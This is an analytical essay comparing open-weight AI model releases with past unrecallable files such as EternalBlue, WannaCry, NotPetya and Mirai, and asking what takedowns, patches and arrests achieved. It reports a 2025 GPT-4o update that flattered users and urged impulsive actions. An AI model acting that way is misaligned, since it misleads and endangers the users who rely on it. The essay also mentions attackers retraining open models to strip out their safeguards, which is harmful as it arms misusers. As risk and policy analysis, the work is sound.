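# Leaked Exploits and Banned Files as Precedents for AI Models That Cannot Be Recalled

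## When a release cannot be recalled

An unrecallable release is a digital file that people have copied so widely that nobody can remove or change every copy. The well-known examples come from computer security, copyright and gun control: EternalBlue, an attack program that leaked from the US National Security Agency; DeCSS, a small program that decrypts DVDs; and the Liberator, a set of files for 3D-printing a pistol. AI models are now another example, because many developers publish them for anyone to download. A developer or government that regrets such a release has only the options that remain afterward, and the older cases show what happened when people tried them.

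### What gets released

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights and that training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for a cheap portable drive, and the model runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Nearly all the expense is in training, since copying the weights costs next to nothing.

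Most people use AI through hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can change the model, refuse a customer or shut the model down. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has none of these powers over the copies. Calling such models "open source", as people often do, overstates their openness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for recall, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

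Copying makes the release permanent. A developer can ask the sites that distribute its weights to stop new downloads, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but it cannot remove existing copies, and their owners can share them over peer-to-peer networks. The developer also has no way of knowing about a copy running on a machine that never contacts it. License terms give the developer little control. As an example, Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's license prohibited military use.

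Released model weights are as hard to recall as any other digital data in the internet age, according to NTIA's *Public Safety*, an assessment by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Thieves could also release a closed model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centers could withstand the most capable attackers.

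### Two OpenAI releases in 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model in its ChatGPT service. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff monitored the model for two days and concluded by Sunday that its behavior was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday, April 28, began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or know there was a problem.

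In August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. It acknowledged in the model card that if attackers retrained the model for harmful purposes, it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this release with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could reverse the update, but it could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models.

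The comparison is about what OpenAI was able to do, since gpt-oss-120b had no scandal of this kind and OpenAI had no wish to withdraw it. It also slightly overstates the difference. If the open-weight model had been sycophantic, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, and most people who dislike flattery would presumably have switched. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends roughly this approach, since halting downloads slows the spread of a bad model and a safer replacement helps to make it obsolete. But the remedy depends on the people holding copies wanting the correction. Somebody who keeps a model because it will help with fraud has no reason to accept it, so the loss of recall matters more for deliberate misuse than for unintended defects.

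A rollback also doesn't undo the effects a model has already had. Some ChatGPT users had the sycophantic version for several days, and withdrawing it could not reverse anything they had already done with its encouragement. A recall limits how long a harmful product stays in use, and a response to an open-weight release can sometimes do that too, though more slowly and less completely.

### The remaining responses

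When a developer concludes only after release that an open-weight model poses an unacceptable risk, others must respond, including hosting sites, software companies, police and suppliers. Tse and colleagues call these ecosystem-level responses. Across software, copyright, weapons and AI, the available responses fall into six types.

- Removing copies: hosts delete the file from their sites, because a court orders it, because someone asks, or by their own choice. Each such deletion is a takedown.
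- Punishing sharing: prosecutors or rights holders bring cases against people who publish the file or pass it on.
- Repairing what the file attacks: defenders remove the weakness that the file depends on, as a software company does when it issues a patch, an update that removes a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use).
- Controlling a chokepoint: a government or company restricts a scarce input or service that the file's user still needs, such as a gun part that a printer cannot make well.
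- Disrupting or prosecuting users: police and companies act against the people who do harm with the file, by seizing their servers, closing their accounts or charging them with crimes.
- Building in revocation: the developer designs the file before release so that it stops working without continued permission.

Of the responses to a release, only takedowns and penalties for sharing aim to limit the file's spread. A patch makes an exploit (code that uses a vulnerability to make a computer do what the attacker wants) useless against patched machines, but it does not remove any copies of the exploit.

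The options are less clear-cut for AI models. An exploit attacks a particular flaw in particular software, whereas a capable model might help with hacking, fraud or biology, so "repair" involves many separate jobs. Bengio and colleagues list some of them, including stronger account security and offline backups, but note that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harm. Their list also includes a chokepoint, since companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. Computing power is another possible chokepoint, but only for some models. The largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, as Tse and colleagues note, but others, such as the smaller gpt-oss model, need little hardware.

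Revocation would be the most direct answer, but it barely exists. Researchers have proposed encrypting a model's weights so that it runs only after an authorized decryption step, with the keys managed on the graphics processor. Tse and colleagues call this promising but report that nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier-size model. It also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

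### Harm avoided, and compared with what

It is tempting to judge a response by counting the copies that survive it. By that standard almost every response to an unrecallable release fails, which is true by definition and tells us very little. The better measure is

harm avoided = expected harm without the response − expected harm with it.

The number of copies can mislead in either direction. Suppose 10,000 people hold a file and ten of them mean to do damage with it. A campaign that persuades 9,000 people to delete their copies has cut the number by 90 percent and may have prevented nothing, because the ten are the likeliest to have kept theirs. A good patch, by contrast, might prevent most of the damage without deleting a single copy. (A full accounting would also subtract what the response costs the other 9,990, who may have had perfectly good uses for the file.)

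Marginal harm is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Kapoor and colleagues, who call it "marginal risk", estimate it in six steps: identify the threat and the people behind it, establish how much risk exists already, describe the existing defenses, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. In early 2024, they applied these steps to two uses of the open models of that time. They found that the models added little risk to the automated search for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the models too. The models added much more to the production of sexualized images of real people without their consent, because a model adapted to depict a particular person let non-experts do what had once taken skill with Photoshop.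 Neither kind of model could be recalled, so we cannot judge how harmful a release is from its irreversibility alone.

Deleting every copy of a file would prevent only its marginal harm, which is the harm beyond what would happen without the file. Patching the flaw that the file exploits can prevent more, because the patch also stops other tools that rely on the same flaw.

A substitute is another way for the same person to get about the same capability, and where good substitutes exist, the marginal harm is small. The gpt-oss model card describes a test of this. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to raise its biological and chemical capabilities, and compared it on biology tests with existing open models as published. On most of the tests, at least one existing model nearly matched it. If this is right, recalling gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, had that been possible, would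 have done little to hinder a would-be poisoner. OpenAI had an interest in that finding. The reasoning is also risky whoever uses it, because each developer can point to the previous release as the substitute for its own, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

When a response works, some users move from the controlled tool to an uncontrolled one. This displacement can cancel nearly all of the benefit, but it often cancels less than skeptics of takedowns tend to assume. In 2012 a court order made British internet providers block The Pirate Bay, then the dominant piracy site. An early version of *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* found that the order reduced total piracy only slightly. When providers blocked 53 piracy sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and increased their use of legal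 subscription sites by 7 to 12 percent, according to the revised paper (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019). The films were still available, and presumably so were other pirate sites, but finding a pirate site had become enough of a nuisance that some people paid instead. Criminologists who look for displacement after local crime-prevention schemes find it in a minority of cases, and where it occurs it tends to be smaller than the gain.

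This nuisance is called friction, a barrier that stops casual users but not determined ones. Bengio and colleagues expect it to apply to AI models as well. If sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub remove a model, many casual misusers will not find a copy, but motivated ones can still get it from somebody who saved it. Friction should help a good deal where the damage comes from thousands of people acting on a whim, as with fake sexual images, and very little where one patient group could cause a disaster.

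How well a recall works also depends on whether determined users share their work. Tse and colleagues sort the potential users of an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of the model's own developer. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users can then get around the safeguards without the team's skills by downloading the modified version, at least until someone takes that down as well.

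### What the older cases can and cannot tell us

EternalBlue, DeCSS and the printed-gun files are useful precedents because in each case a file became public, a powerful company or government tried to limit the damage, and enough time has passed to see the results. The responses also differed. Microsoft could patch the software that EternalBlue attacked. Film studios had no comparable fix for DeCSS and sued the people distributing it. Governments tried to keep gun files off the internet, and some later targeted the parts and kits that someone making a gun still has to buy.

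The famous leaked exploits and banned files are a biased sample. People remember them because attempts to contain them failed, or at least failed in public. If a host deleted a file within hours, before anyone had saved it, nobody wrote about it. Reasoning only from the famous cases therefore makes takedowns seem less effective than they are, and nobody can calculate by how much. Releases that alarmed experts and then harmed no one are also easy to forget, and leaving them out makes a typical release look more dangerous than it is.

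The precedents are good evidence about mechanisms, such as why an available patch may still fail to protect people, but poor evidence about rates. Three failed takedowns do not show that every takedown fails. Estimating a rate would require research like the British piracy study, which measured what users did after each order, whether or not the order had worked. Such research is hard to do for open-weight models because, as Casper and colleagues observe, their spread, use and effects are difficult to track. Harm that a takedown prevented would be even harder to detect.

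## The EternalBlue leak and the race to patch

EternalBlue is a good test of whether repair works when a release can't be recalled, because Microsoft published its patch a month before the exploit leaked. The patch protected machines against the exploit, though people sometimes cite two very damaging attacks that used EternalBlue as proof that patching failed. Those attacks succeeded because many machines didn't have the patch, and the second attack also had other ways to spread.

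### From secret tool to public file

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was using EternalBlue by about 2012. Former employees later told the *Washington Post* that it brought in "unreal" intelligence, and one compared using it to fishing with dynamite. Drawing on those interviews, emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to "Fish DoD with Dynamite"* (2017) points out that early versions often crashed the target's computer, so a victim might have noticed the exploit and turned it against the US military. The NSA kept the flaw secret. Some officials had discussed telling Microsoft about it, but others saw disclosure as disarmament, according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017).

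In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the "Equation Group", a hacking operation that most experts take to be the NSA's. The security writer Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, presumed the group was Russian, but nobody has proved it. The group tried to auction its main haul but did not get the price it wanted (mnemonic, 2017).

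Caudill (2017) notes that the first files were posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and quickly removed. The takedown achieved little because the files included an encrypted archive, and people still had copies of it when the Shadow Brokers published the password in April 2017.

In January 2017 the group posted screenshots that named its Windows exploits. By then or soon afterward, the NSA privately warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, as Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft normally releases security updates once a month, but it postponed the February batch. The flaw may have been the reason, though nobody outside the company has shown this.

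On March 14 Microsoft released the patch, MS17-010, for every version of Windows that it still supported. The patch did not stand out in the March release, which contained two months' worth of fixes. In a roundup for customers, the security company Trend Micro gave more prominence to a different update and mentioned MS17-010 as another one for the same part of Windows. The NSA did not tell the public how dangerous the flaw was. Administrators therefore had no particular reason to install the patch before the others.

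The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. The ransomware WannaCry struck on May 12, and NotPetya, a more destructive program, on June 27. Defenders had a head start (time to protect themselves before attackers get a capability) of 31 days before the leak, 59 before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya.

### How a worm spreads without a click

EternalBlue could attack a computer without any action by its user, whereas most attacks on ordinary users need them to do something, such as open an attachment or type a password into a fake website. It targeted the part of Windows that shares files and printers between computers, which follows a set of rules called Server Message Block (SMB). A computer that shares files runs a program that processes messages from other machines as they arrive, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard.

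The flaw was in how Windows processed some of those messages. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explains that an attacker could run code on a machine using the oldest version of SMB by sending it a specially made message.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Once a worm using EternalBlue had infected one computer, it searched for others that would accept SMB messages and attacked them in the same way. Office computers usually accept these messages from one another to share files, so a single infection could spread through a whole building. A firewall that blocked SMB messages from the internet could keep the worm out, even if the machines behind it lacked the patch.

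### Counting the backdoors

The leak also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer. Attackers used EternalBlue and related exploits to install it. Infected machines answered a certain network query in a distinctive way, so researchers could count infections without logging in to the machines.

Several people scanned for DoublePulsar infections within two weeks of the leak. r00t, in *DoublePulsar Global Implants*, describes two scans by the security company Below0Day and quotes a later figure from BinaryEdge, a Swiss company whose earlier scans SC Magazine covered. The Register (2017) gives one count by Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, and another by the researcher Robert Graham. Threatpost's *NSA’s DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* gives a larger count from Tentler's unfinished scans.

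| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| April 18 | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| April 20 | Tentler, preliminary | 15,196 |
| By April 21 | Graham | about 41,000 |
| April 21 | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| April 21 | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| Late April | Tentler, unfinished | 62,000–65,000 |
| April 24 | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| April 26 | BinaryEdge | more than 344,000 |

Below0Day and BinaryEdge both found more infections when they repeated their own scans, so some of the increase is real. Tentler's first figure is low partly because it came from a preliminary search with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

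The two counts for April 21 are harder to reconcile. BinaryEdge found almost twice as many infections as Below0Day, although both companies looked for machines with the same network port open and tested them with the same detection script, according to Silicon UK's account of BinaryEdge's method. Possible explanations include differences in how many addresses each scan reached, how long it waited for an answer and what time of day it ran. Timing matters because restarting a computer removed DoublePulsar, so a machine infected in the morning could be clean by the evening. The published descriptions are too brief to tell which of these differences mattered most.

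Percentages are even less reliable than the counts. Below0Day's second count was about 1 percent of the 5.2 million machines it found with the file-sharing port open. SC Magazine called all 5.2 million vulnerable, but an open port doesn't show that a machine lacks the patch. Tentler put the infected share of vulnerable machines at about 3 percent in one estimate and about 25 percent in another. A safer estimate is that tens of thousands of machines had the backdoor within a week of the leak and probably well over 100,000 within two weeks.

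The scans counted only machines reachable from the open internet and missed vulnerable computers behind firewalls. Even so, the published counts gave more than two weeks' warning that many people had not installed the patch.

### WannaCry and the NHS

WannaCry locked the files on a computer and demanded payment to unlock them, then used EternalBlue to find more machines. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). SC Magazine put the total higher, at more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries.

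The auditors focused on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where they found that WannaCry had affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of computers or equipment. The other 46 reported no infections but were disrupted, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organizations, including 595 family doctors' practices.

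Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated about 19,500 in all, by assuming the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments canceled. The NHS did not count diverted ambulances or canceled appointments with family doctors, and it did not calculate the cost of the attack. Its organizations reported no harm to patients, but this relied on local staff noticing any harm and linking it to the attack.

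Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on March 17 and April 28 asking trusts to install it. Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer routinely patched, ran on about 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment, so old software was a smaller part of the problem than people tend to assume.

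But NHS Digital could not force anyone to comply, and the health department had no formal way of checking who had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none passed. Only the manufacturer could update some medical equipment, such as certain MRI scanners with Windows XP built in. A trust could disconnect such a scanner from the network, but staff might then have to transfer scans by hand.

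### Why NotPetya reached patched machines

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes needed to unlock files, so paying the ransom could not recover them. Its purpose was to cripple Ukrainian organizations. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a trusted accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes, and the update installed it directly. NotPetya reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices and then spread through their networks.

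After infecting a computer, NotPetya searched its memory for passwords and active logins. If it found a network administrator's, it could use ordinary Windows tools to log in to other computers and run there, which looked like normal administrator activity. The MS17-010 patch did not stop this, because it fixed a flaw in how Windows handled certain messages and did not affect whether a machine accepted a correct password. Microsoft (2017) warned that one infected machine could be enough to affect a whole network.

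According to a later analysis by Microsoft (2017), NotPetya tried EternalBlue or a related exploit on a target only after its other methods of spreading had failed. The leaked exploits could still get it into an unpatched machine, where it could take stored passwords and use them to access patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers might lose most of them because of the few it had missed.

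It is unclear how much of NotPetya's damage EternalBlue caused. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes the ease with which NotPetya moved between networks to the leaked exploit. Microsoft observed that it spread more by using stolen identities than through the SMB flaw, probably because so many organizations had hurried to patch after WannaCry. Microsoft had an interest in playing down a flaw in its own software, but its account fits the order in which NotPetya tried its methods. EternalBlue's marginal harm was the damage NotPetya did beyond what it would have done with stolen identities alone. Nobody seems to have measured that harm, but it was certainly less than NotPetya's total damage.

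Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and news reports and found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that reported losses from the attack, totaling about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck reported losses of $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

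The attack also hurt companies that depended on those eight. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that these customers' profits fell by $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and that the damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. This estimate comes from a statistical model, and the first version of the study put the customers' losses at $15 billion, as Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. Some of the lost profit presumably went to competitors that could still deliver, so the loss to the world economy was smaller than the loss to these customers.

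The most familiar estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats it without a calculation. The sum of $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion is close but does not confirm the estimate, because the study left out hospitals, government agencies, and companies based in Ukraine, where the attack hit hardest.

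### What each response achieved

Attackers did not defeat the March patch, though people say it failed. The National Audit Office found that every NHS organization WannaCry infected had Windows machines that were unpatched or too old for support, and it reports no case of the worm getting past the patch. If Microsoft's explanation is right, the same flaw was less useful to NotPetya because WannaCry had frightened organizations into patching.

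Many machines did not get the patch in time. Some of the delay was due to neglect, but some had sensible reasons. Firms worry that an update will break software they rely on, and merged hospital trusts were running many versions of Windows at once. A 59-day head start is short for organizations like these, especially when nobody has told them that this update matters more than the rest.

The patch does not account for every machine that escaped, either. By the Sunday evening after the attack, 3,486 family doctors' practices, or 44 percent, had installed the necessary patches, which implies that England had about 7,900 practices. WannaCry infected 595 of them, or about 7.5 percent. Over half had not patched two days after the attack began, and most of these escaped anyway. Firewalls may have protected some, and most practices close at weekends. Others probably escaped because WannaCry shut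 itself down if it could reach a certain web address, which a researcher had registered.

Before locking a computer's files, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that no one had registered, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the evening of May 12, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher studying the worm, noticed the address and registered it. He did not realize at first that this would act as a kill switch, a means of shutting a program down from outside. From then on, copies of WannaCry that could reach the address shut down without locking files.

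Hutchins disabled WannaCry by registering a web address, which costs a few dollars. This probably prevented more harm per dollar than anything else anyone did about EternalBlue. WannaCry locked out 34 NHS trusts, and the National Audit Office found 21 more with systems that had tried to contact the address but had not been locked. Some of these may have caught the worm after Hutchins disabled it, while others may only have been contacting the address as part of their own security checks. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in two regions, and NHS officials thought this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

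The kill switch in effect revoked WannaCry by accident, and it worked only because WannaCry's makers had built the check into the program. It could not unlock files that WannaCry had already locked, and it did not affect EternalBlue itself, which anyone could put into a new program without the check. NotPetya's makers did so within seven weeks, and other attackers kept using the exploit for years.

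Microsoft released an emergency patch for Windows XP on May 13, the day after the WannaCry outbreak began. The patch could not help machines that were already locked, and the kill switch had by then stopped most of the damage, so its main value was protection against later attacks. Even a March release would probably not have changed the outcome in the NHS very much, because XP machines were a minority of those infected there. It would have helped most with equipment that hospitals could not easily replace, and only where the manufacturer was willing to install it.

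Governments also pursued the attackers. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and then the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, with a vague threat of retaliation. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry later that year. In October 2020 a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital network, lost the use of its most important computer systems for about a week.

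Indictments like these can establish who did what and may restrict where the defendants travel. They could not undo the damage, and the defendants were in Russia, out of reach of American courts. There is little sign that public blame restrained the group. According to the indictment, its members attacked investigators of a nerve-agent poisoning in April 2018 and targets in Georgia into 2019, all after the February announcement. They might have done more without the publicity, but no available evidence can show that.

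### If the exploit had leaked without a patch

The *Washington Post* asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the exploits in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch ready. Parts of the question can be answered.

On April 18, four days after the leak, Below0Day's first scan found DoublePulsar on 30,626 machines. If there had been no patch, an administrator who installed every update on time would have been as exposed that week as one who installed none. Administrators could only have blocked SMB messages at the firewall or turned off the old version of SMB, which would have protected some networks and broken file sharing or old equipment on others.

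The number of vulnerable machines also affects how fast a worm spreads. If a worm tries addresses at random, its growth rate is at first proportional to the share of addresses that have a vulnerable machine. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of otherwise vulnerable machines had the patch on May 12. Without the patch, the worm would have found victims five times as often. If it had been doubling every hour, it would instead have doubled every 12 minutes until it began to run out of machines. By the time someone found a kill switch on the first evening, the worm would have done much more of its damage.

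Microsoft would have rushed out a patch, but it is hard to know how quickly. The NSA's warning came in early 2017 and the patch on March 14, so the patch took at most about ten weeks, including the delay of the February release. Microsoft's one-day response for Windows XP is a poor guide, because its engineers already understood the flaw and had fixed it in newer versions. If an emergency patch had taken two weeks, it might still have come before WannaCry, which appeared four weeks after the leak, but organizations that had trouble installing a patch in 59 days would have had only 14.

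Better evidence would require records of which computers on the affected networks had the patch on May 12, which ones the worm attacked before Hutchins registered the address, and which ones it infected. Comparing patched and unpatched machines on the same network would show how much protection the patch gave, and the overall share of patched machines would show how much larger the outbreak could have been. The NHS figures cannot support either estimate, because they count organizations rather than machines and the NHS did not know before the attack which trusts had installed the patch.

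An espionage group linked to China used related NSA tools before there was a patch, which offers a partial comparison. Symantec's *Buckeye*, named after the group, describes attacks from March 2016 on targets in Hong Kong and Belgium, and later in Luxembourg, Vietnam and the Philippines. The group used a version of DoublePulsar and one of the flaws that MS17-010 later repaired, though not EternalBlue itself. It appears to have been stealing information quietly, and no worm resulted. An unpatched flaw therefore need not cause an outbreak when one careful spy agency is exploiting it, but once an exploit is public, the worst outcome depends on the most reckless person who downloads it.

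### Should the NSA have told Microsoft sooner?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed governments for "stockpiling" software flaws that they could not keep secret, and compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. But removing a stolen missile from an arsenal doesn't protect the people it is aimed at, whereas telling Microsoft about the flaw would have let the company protect nearly everyone, which counts even more against the NSA.

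One argument for early disclosure is that it would have allowed more time to patch. If the NSA had reported the flaw around 2012, organizations would have had about five years to install the patch, and new computers would have come with it. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so the old machines that needed an emergency patch in 2017 could have received an ordinary one. Some computers would still have gone unpatched, but surely fewer than after the actual 59 days.

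The agency's defenders reply that disclosure would have sacrificed a great deal of intelligence for a small gain in security. If nobody else is likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret exposes the public to little extra danger. Schneier's count of the vulnerabilities offers some support. The leaked tools used eight Windows vulnerabilities, three of which Microsoft had already patched. Someone else found and used one of the remaining five by 2014. The other four, including the flaw behind EternalBlue, went unpatched until the NSA warned Microsoft. That looks like a low rate of rediscovery, but the count can include only rediscoveries that became public, and a rival spy agency that found one of the flaws would also have kept it secret.

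Symantec's findings, published two years later, weaken this reply. The flaws Buckeye was exploiting in March 2016 included one of those four, which went unpatched for another year. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely observed an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from the network traffic. If so, this was not an independent discovery, and counting independent discoveries misses the danger. Each use of an exploit sends a copy of the technique to the target, so the NSA was most likely to give away the tool it found most useful. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) adds that when a country like China takes over a tool in this way, it can open the same route to other attackers.

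The US government's procedure for these decisions is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the risk of leaving it unpatched. Former NSA director Keith Alexander said the agency disclosed 90 percent of the flaws it found. Techdirt doubted the figure. Even if it is accurate, we can learn little about the policy from it, because the most useful flaws are also the most dangerous, and an agency could keep all of the worst ones while disclosing 90 percent.

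None of this shows that the NSA should report every flaw on the day it finds one. The intelligence from EternalBlue may have been very valuable, though outsiders cannot judge. The agency's delay after the first leak is much harder to defend. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers proved that they had some of its tools. Schneier presumed from the dates on the files and the versions of Windows they worked on that the theft happened in 2012 or 2013, so the NSA had reason to suspect that the group had any tool in use at that time. It did not warn Microsoft until early 2017. A warning in August could have added several months to the 31-day head start.

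## Acting against servers after the Mirai and Cobalt Strike leaks

Unlike the flaw behind EternalBlue, Mirai and the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike could not be stopped with a single patch. Mirai took over cameras and home routers, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for testing security. Criminals who used either program controlled other people's machines through servers, so police and companies went after the servers and the people running them. Misuse of Cobalt Strike fell sharply, though many criminals seem to have moved to other tools. Similar action against websites that sell attacks like Mirai's reduced those attacks for about six weeks at most.

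### How Mirai multiplied

A botnet is a network of infected devices controlled by one operator. Mirai's operators used theirs for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a website so much traffic that real visitors cannot reach it. Mirai infected mostly security cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords. The devices came from dozens of manufacturers, and many had no easy way to receive updates.

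*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced the first infections to August 1, 2016. Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 in September. On September 21 it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on that site.

On September 30 Mirai's author, who used the name Anna-senpai, published the source code on Hack Forums, a site popular with low-level hackers. The author hoped copycats would build their own botnets and help hide the original, according to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016). SecurityWeek reported that the author claimed to have infected as many as 380,000 devices, but said the number began to drop once Mirai was in the news. If so, the code was already becoming less valuable to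 its author before the release, which also meant that having a copy no longer identified someone as the author.

Copycats soon appeared. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests several competing operators, although they could not prove that a different person ran each group. On October 21, 2016, three weeks after the release, one of the newer botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach, even though the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services. This botnet was the largest of all by one rough measure, although its operators made no visible improvements to the published code.

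Would-be attackers already had BASHLITE, an older program that worked in much the same way, but Mirai's release gave them one that found vulnerable devices more efficiently and tried many more passwords.

The Mirai leak probably added more operators than infected devices. Softpedia reported in October that copycats had more than doubled the size of the botnet, but Antonakakis and colleagues, who estimated the number of active devices every hour, found that infections did not peak until late November, at 600,000. By then one variant had added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. Before that, the operators were competing for the same badly protected devices. Mirai shut down rival malware on the devices it infected, and some operators attacked one another's control servers.

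Infections had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service because of the router exploit, quickly sent their routers an automatic update. Elsewhere the fall was concentrated in a few networks. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent, and that company and two others accounted for about 30 percent of the total decrease. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some network operators had acted against Mirai, but did not establish what those operators had done.

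The arrests explain little of this fall. Krebs named a suspected author in January 2017, and police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker on February 23, five days before the study's data end. Three men pleaded guilty in the United States that December to creating Mirai. The guilty pleas dealt with the people behind the original botnet, but everyone else still had the code. SecurityWeek later reported that variants were still growing after the developer was caught. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analyzed more than 32,000 samples of the malware, and Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* shows that the family was still active a decade after the release.

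### What seizures and arrests do to attack services

Better measurements exist for booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks to people with little technical skill, often for a few dollars a month. Mirai's operators attacked many of the same kinds of victims, especially game servers. Booters typically use a different technique from Mirai, so the comparison is imperfect, but police use the same tactics against both.

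*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of booter seizures by American, British and Dutch police. The researchers, three of them at Cambridge, had some reason to hope the operation would succeed, because they had helped the police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, but their results were not very favourable.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
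| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Change in attacks worldwide | 20–40 percent lower, for six weeks at most | No clear change |

The second wave looks worse partly because nine of its 11 targets had already come back after the first wave, so the police were dealing with the most persistent operators.

Booters that returned after the first wave got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. The number of attacks recovered anyway, apparently because new booters opened and customers found other services. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

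A 20 to 40 percent cut in attacks lasting six weeks prevents as many attacks as normally occur in about one to two and a half weeks. This is probably an overestimate. The first wave of seizures took place around Christmas, when attacks often decline, and Vu and colleagues treat the measured drop as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

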